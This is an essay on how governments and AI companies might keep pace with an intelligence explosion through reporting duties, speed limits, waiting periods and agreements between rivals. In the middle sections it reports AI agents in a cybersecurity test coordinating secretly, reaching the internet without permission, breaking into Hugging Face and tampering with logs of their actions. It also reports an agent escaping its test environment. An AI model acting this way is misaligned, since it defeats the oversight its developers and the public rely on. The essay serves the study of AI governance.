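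| United Nations: drafting rules on autonomous weapons | 2 years | 100 times |

Reporting deadlines are short enough to keep up with much faster AI progress, but making the rules takes far longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. That draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

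Time horizons measure the length of tasks AI can do, not how dangerous it is, and a hundredfold increase doesn't make a law a hundred times worse. A duty to report any serious incident can remain useful at any level of capability, but a rule that names particular models, tests or uses will become outdated much faster. Legislators who expect rapid progress should therefore prefer general duties and let a regulator update the details.

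Institutions can also move quickly. The EU amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect just four months after the amendment came into force. The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, dates from 29 September 2026. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A voluntary agreement is quicker to make than a law, but companies can abandon it more easily.

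Banking gives the best example of how to prepare. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, 10 March 2023, and by Sunday evening US regulators had guaranteed all its deposits. They could act in two days because Congress had given them the power in 1991. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Congress had to pass a new law before the government could rescue other banks, and that took 18 days and a failed vote. Even that was fast for a legislature, and it happened because the damage was already obvious. An intelligence explosion inside a company might not cause obvious damage that would prompt legislators to act.

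### Preparing to act faster

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare, then act as evidence arrives, but governments don't have the evidence this requires. Companies first use their most capable systems internally, and current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify what companies should measure. A company could therefore report every incident within the 72-hour deadline without revealing that its research was accelerating, because acceleration doesn't count as an incident.

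They suggest that governments require companies to report three kinds of information:

- how likely an explosion is, including what limits the company's research and how it divides its research spending;
- whether one has begun, including the share of research that AI does and the pace at which algorithms improve;
- how people oversee the AI systems, including where those systems influence important research decisions and what has gone wrong.

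Anthropic has started to publish some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The company also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Chan and colleagues compare such arrangements to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing inspectors at power plants. Inspectors on site can notice a change in days, whereas an annual report could arrive too late.

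Governments also need to know how they would use the information. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI, and war games to practise those plans. A plan that worked like the 1991 banking law would name the official who decides, the evidence that official needs and the actions the law allows.

AI could speed up government itself by summarising evidence, drafting rules and checking them against existing law. The gain depends on how much of the delay is paperwork. If half of a two-year process is research and drafting, and AI makes that half instantaneous, the process would still take a year, during which AI time horizons could grow tenfold. Much of that year may go on hearings, public comments and bargaining, because people need time to find out about a proposal and object to it. Removing those steps would make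 the process faster but remove some of the reasons to trust it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving every problem to a future superintelligence, even one that does what people want. Better AI might eventually give better advice, but some of the problems will arrive first. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the explosion, presumably because each party will concede more while it might still be the loser.

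### Buying time

How far an institution falls behind depends on how many times a capability doubles while the institution responds, so making the technology take twice as long to double helps as much as halving the response time. To limit growth to fourfold during a two-year drafting period, time horizons would have to double only once a year, a little less than a third of their current pace.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the risks of powerful models from the weak ones they had then. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, if they spend the time on safety.

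He changed his mind because AI was accelerating AI research and because of an incident in July, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet.

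He proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work within each leading company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step. The second may require government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.

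On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to continue building more intelligent AI while limiting how far its abilities exceed people's. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't specify where that first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

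OpenAI and Anthropic have each already slowed down alone. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, "at a real competitive cost". In late November, Anthropic delayed its next model's main training run by six weeks (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Six weeks is less than half the current doubling time, and a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Shared limits would avoid that problem if everyone kept to them.

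### What should a speed limit measure?

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently.

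Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's figures and three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares the aim of preventing self-improvement without human oversight, but objects that perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. The capability scores below, which Faisal reports from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, show how much this matters for OpenAI's models.

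| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress for years. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though it has improved quickly since.

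Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, explains that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Or it could obey the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

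Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. It found that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the growth of time horizons slowed by the same proportion, they would lengthen about 11-fold in two years instead of 100-fold. That would be much slower, but still too fast for most legislatures. It is also close to the best case, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

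These objections rule out perplexity as the only limit. Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who first proposed it, wanted to combine it with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than they seem to in this exchange. Kaplan would add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. The last is closest to what worries people, but also the hardest to measure. Even with access to internal data, METR produced estimates for Anthropic both above and below 2, so people could easily dispute whether a company had exceeded a legal limit of 2.

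A waiting period would need less measurement. Faisal describes a proposal by Amodei under which companies wouldn't use a new frontier model for AI research until a set number of days after training, which would set a minimum generation time. If a round now takes three months, a 60-day wait would lengthen it to five. If AI later cut the rest of the round to two weeks, the same wait would make the round about five times as long. The rule would slow the loop most when it was running fastest. Companies could still improve older models during the wait, so regulators would have to decide how large an improvement counts as a new model.

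### Agreements between rivals

Two rivals may both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each would gain most by speeding up while the other kept a promise to go slowly. An agreement can last only if each can detect cheating before it produces a decisive lead. Three months of undetected cheating would allow less than one doubling of AI time horizons at the current pace, but six doublings if capability doubled every half month. An agreement is therefore much easier to police before an intelligence explosion than during one, and Chan and colleagues want governments to develop tools now for checking compliance.

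Earlier arms treaties covered things that were easier to count. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles in 1987, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and checked what came through the gate. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running AI systems that do research, and someone can email a better algorithm to another site.

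Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to how capable a model is. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the best, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California's law uses to define a frontier model. So a model could be among the best in the world and still not meet the law's definition.

Evaluators inside AI companies could check software that satellites can't see, but this is much harder to arrange between hostile countries. Amodei wants evaluators to have access like an employee's, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors that much access. The two countries would have to settle for something narrower, such as equipment that records how much computing goes to training without revealing the code. Until they trust such equipment, agreements between companies in one country are more realistic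 than a global limit, though foreign competition restricts how much those companies will agree to slow down.

Governments could still reduce the risk of war. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI might attack first. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share information about incidents and state in advance how they would try to deter a rival from rapidly expanding automated AI research. This might prevent a government from mistaking a routine training run for an attempt to gain such an advantage, though it wouldn't slow AI progress.

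### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI progress would delay cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to around six million deaths that AI could have prevented.

Now suppose the danger is a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The six million deaths from a year's delay would be about 0.075% of the world's population, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. People who put the risk at several per cent, and believe a year of safety research could remove a tenth of it, should accept the delay. So should some people who are far less worried. The delay would also cause fewer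 deaths if clinical trials, rather than a lack of discoveries, were holding medicine back.

But the calculation depends on using the year well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of AI developers and governments. If companies spent the year on products, or a less careful rival used it to take the lead, the delay could lead to millions of deaths without reducing the risk, and might even increase it.

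### Who would control the limits?

A government that can stop AI research can also choose whose research to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except a favoured one, which might then help the government win elections, watch opponents or dominate other countries. Using AI inside government poses a similar danger. Leaders who seize power today need soldiers and officials to obey them, and some may refuse, but if AI did that work, leaders would need fewer people to cooperate.

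Leaving the companies to set their own limits isn't obviously better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. A limit on progress could protect the leader from competitors. OpenAI and any other company that helps choose how progress is measured have the same conflict of interest. Pachocki also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, although its contributors were writing in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

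Legislators can design these powers to reduce both dangers. A law could apply to every company above a published threshold, including the government's own suppliers, and leave the measurements to several independent evaluators. Courts could review each order to stop work, and the powers could expire unless legislators renewed them. Chan and colleagues would also require government AI to follow the law, and would give AI tools for detecting abuse to citizens and other branches of government. Court review takes time, so judges would have to hear urgent cases after a short pause had begun. A company could recover from a mistaken two-week pause much more easily than anyone could undo the release of a dangerous system.
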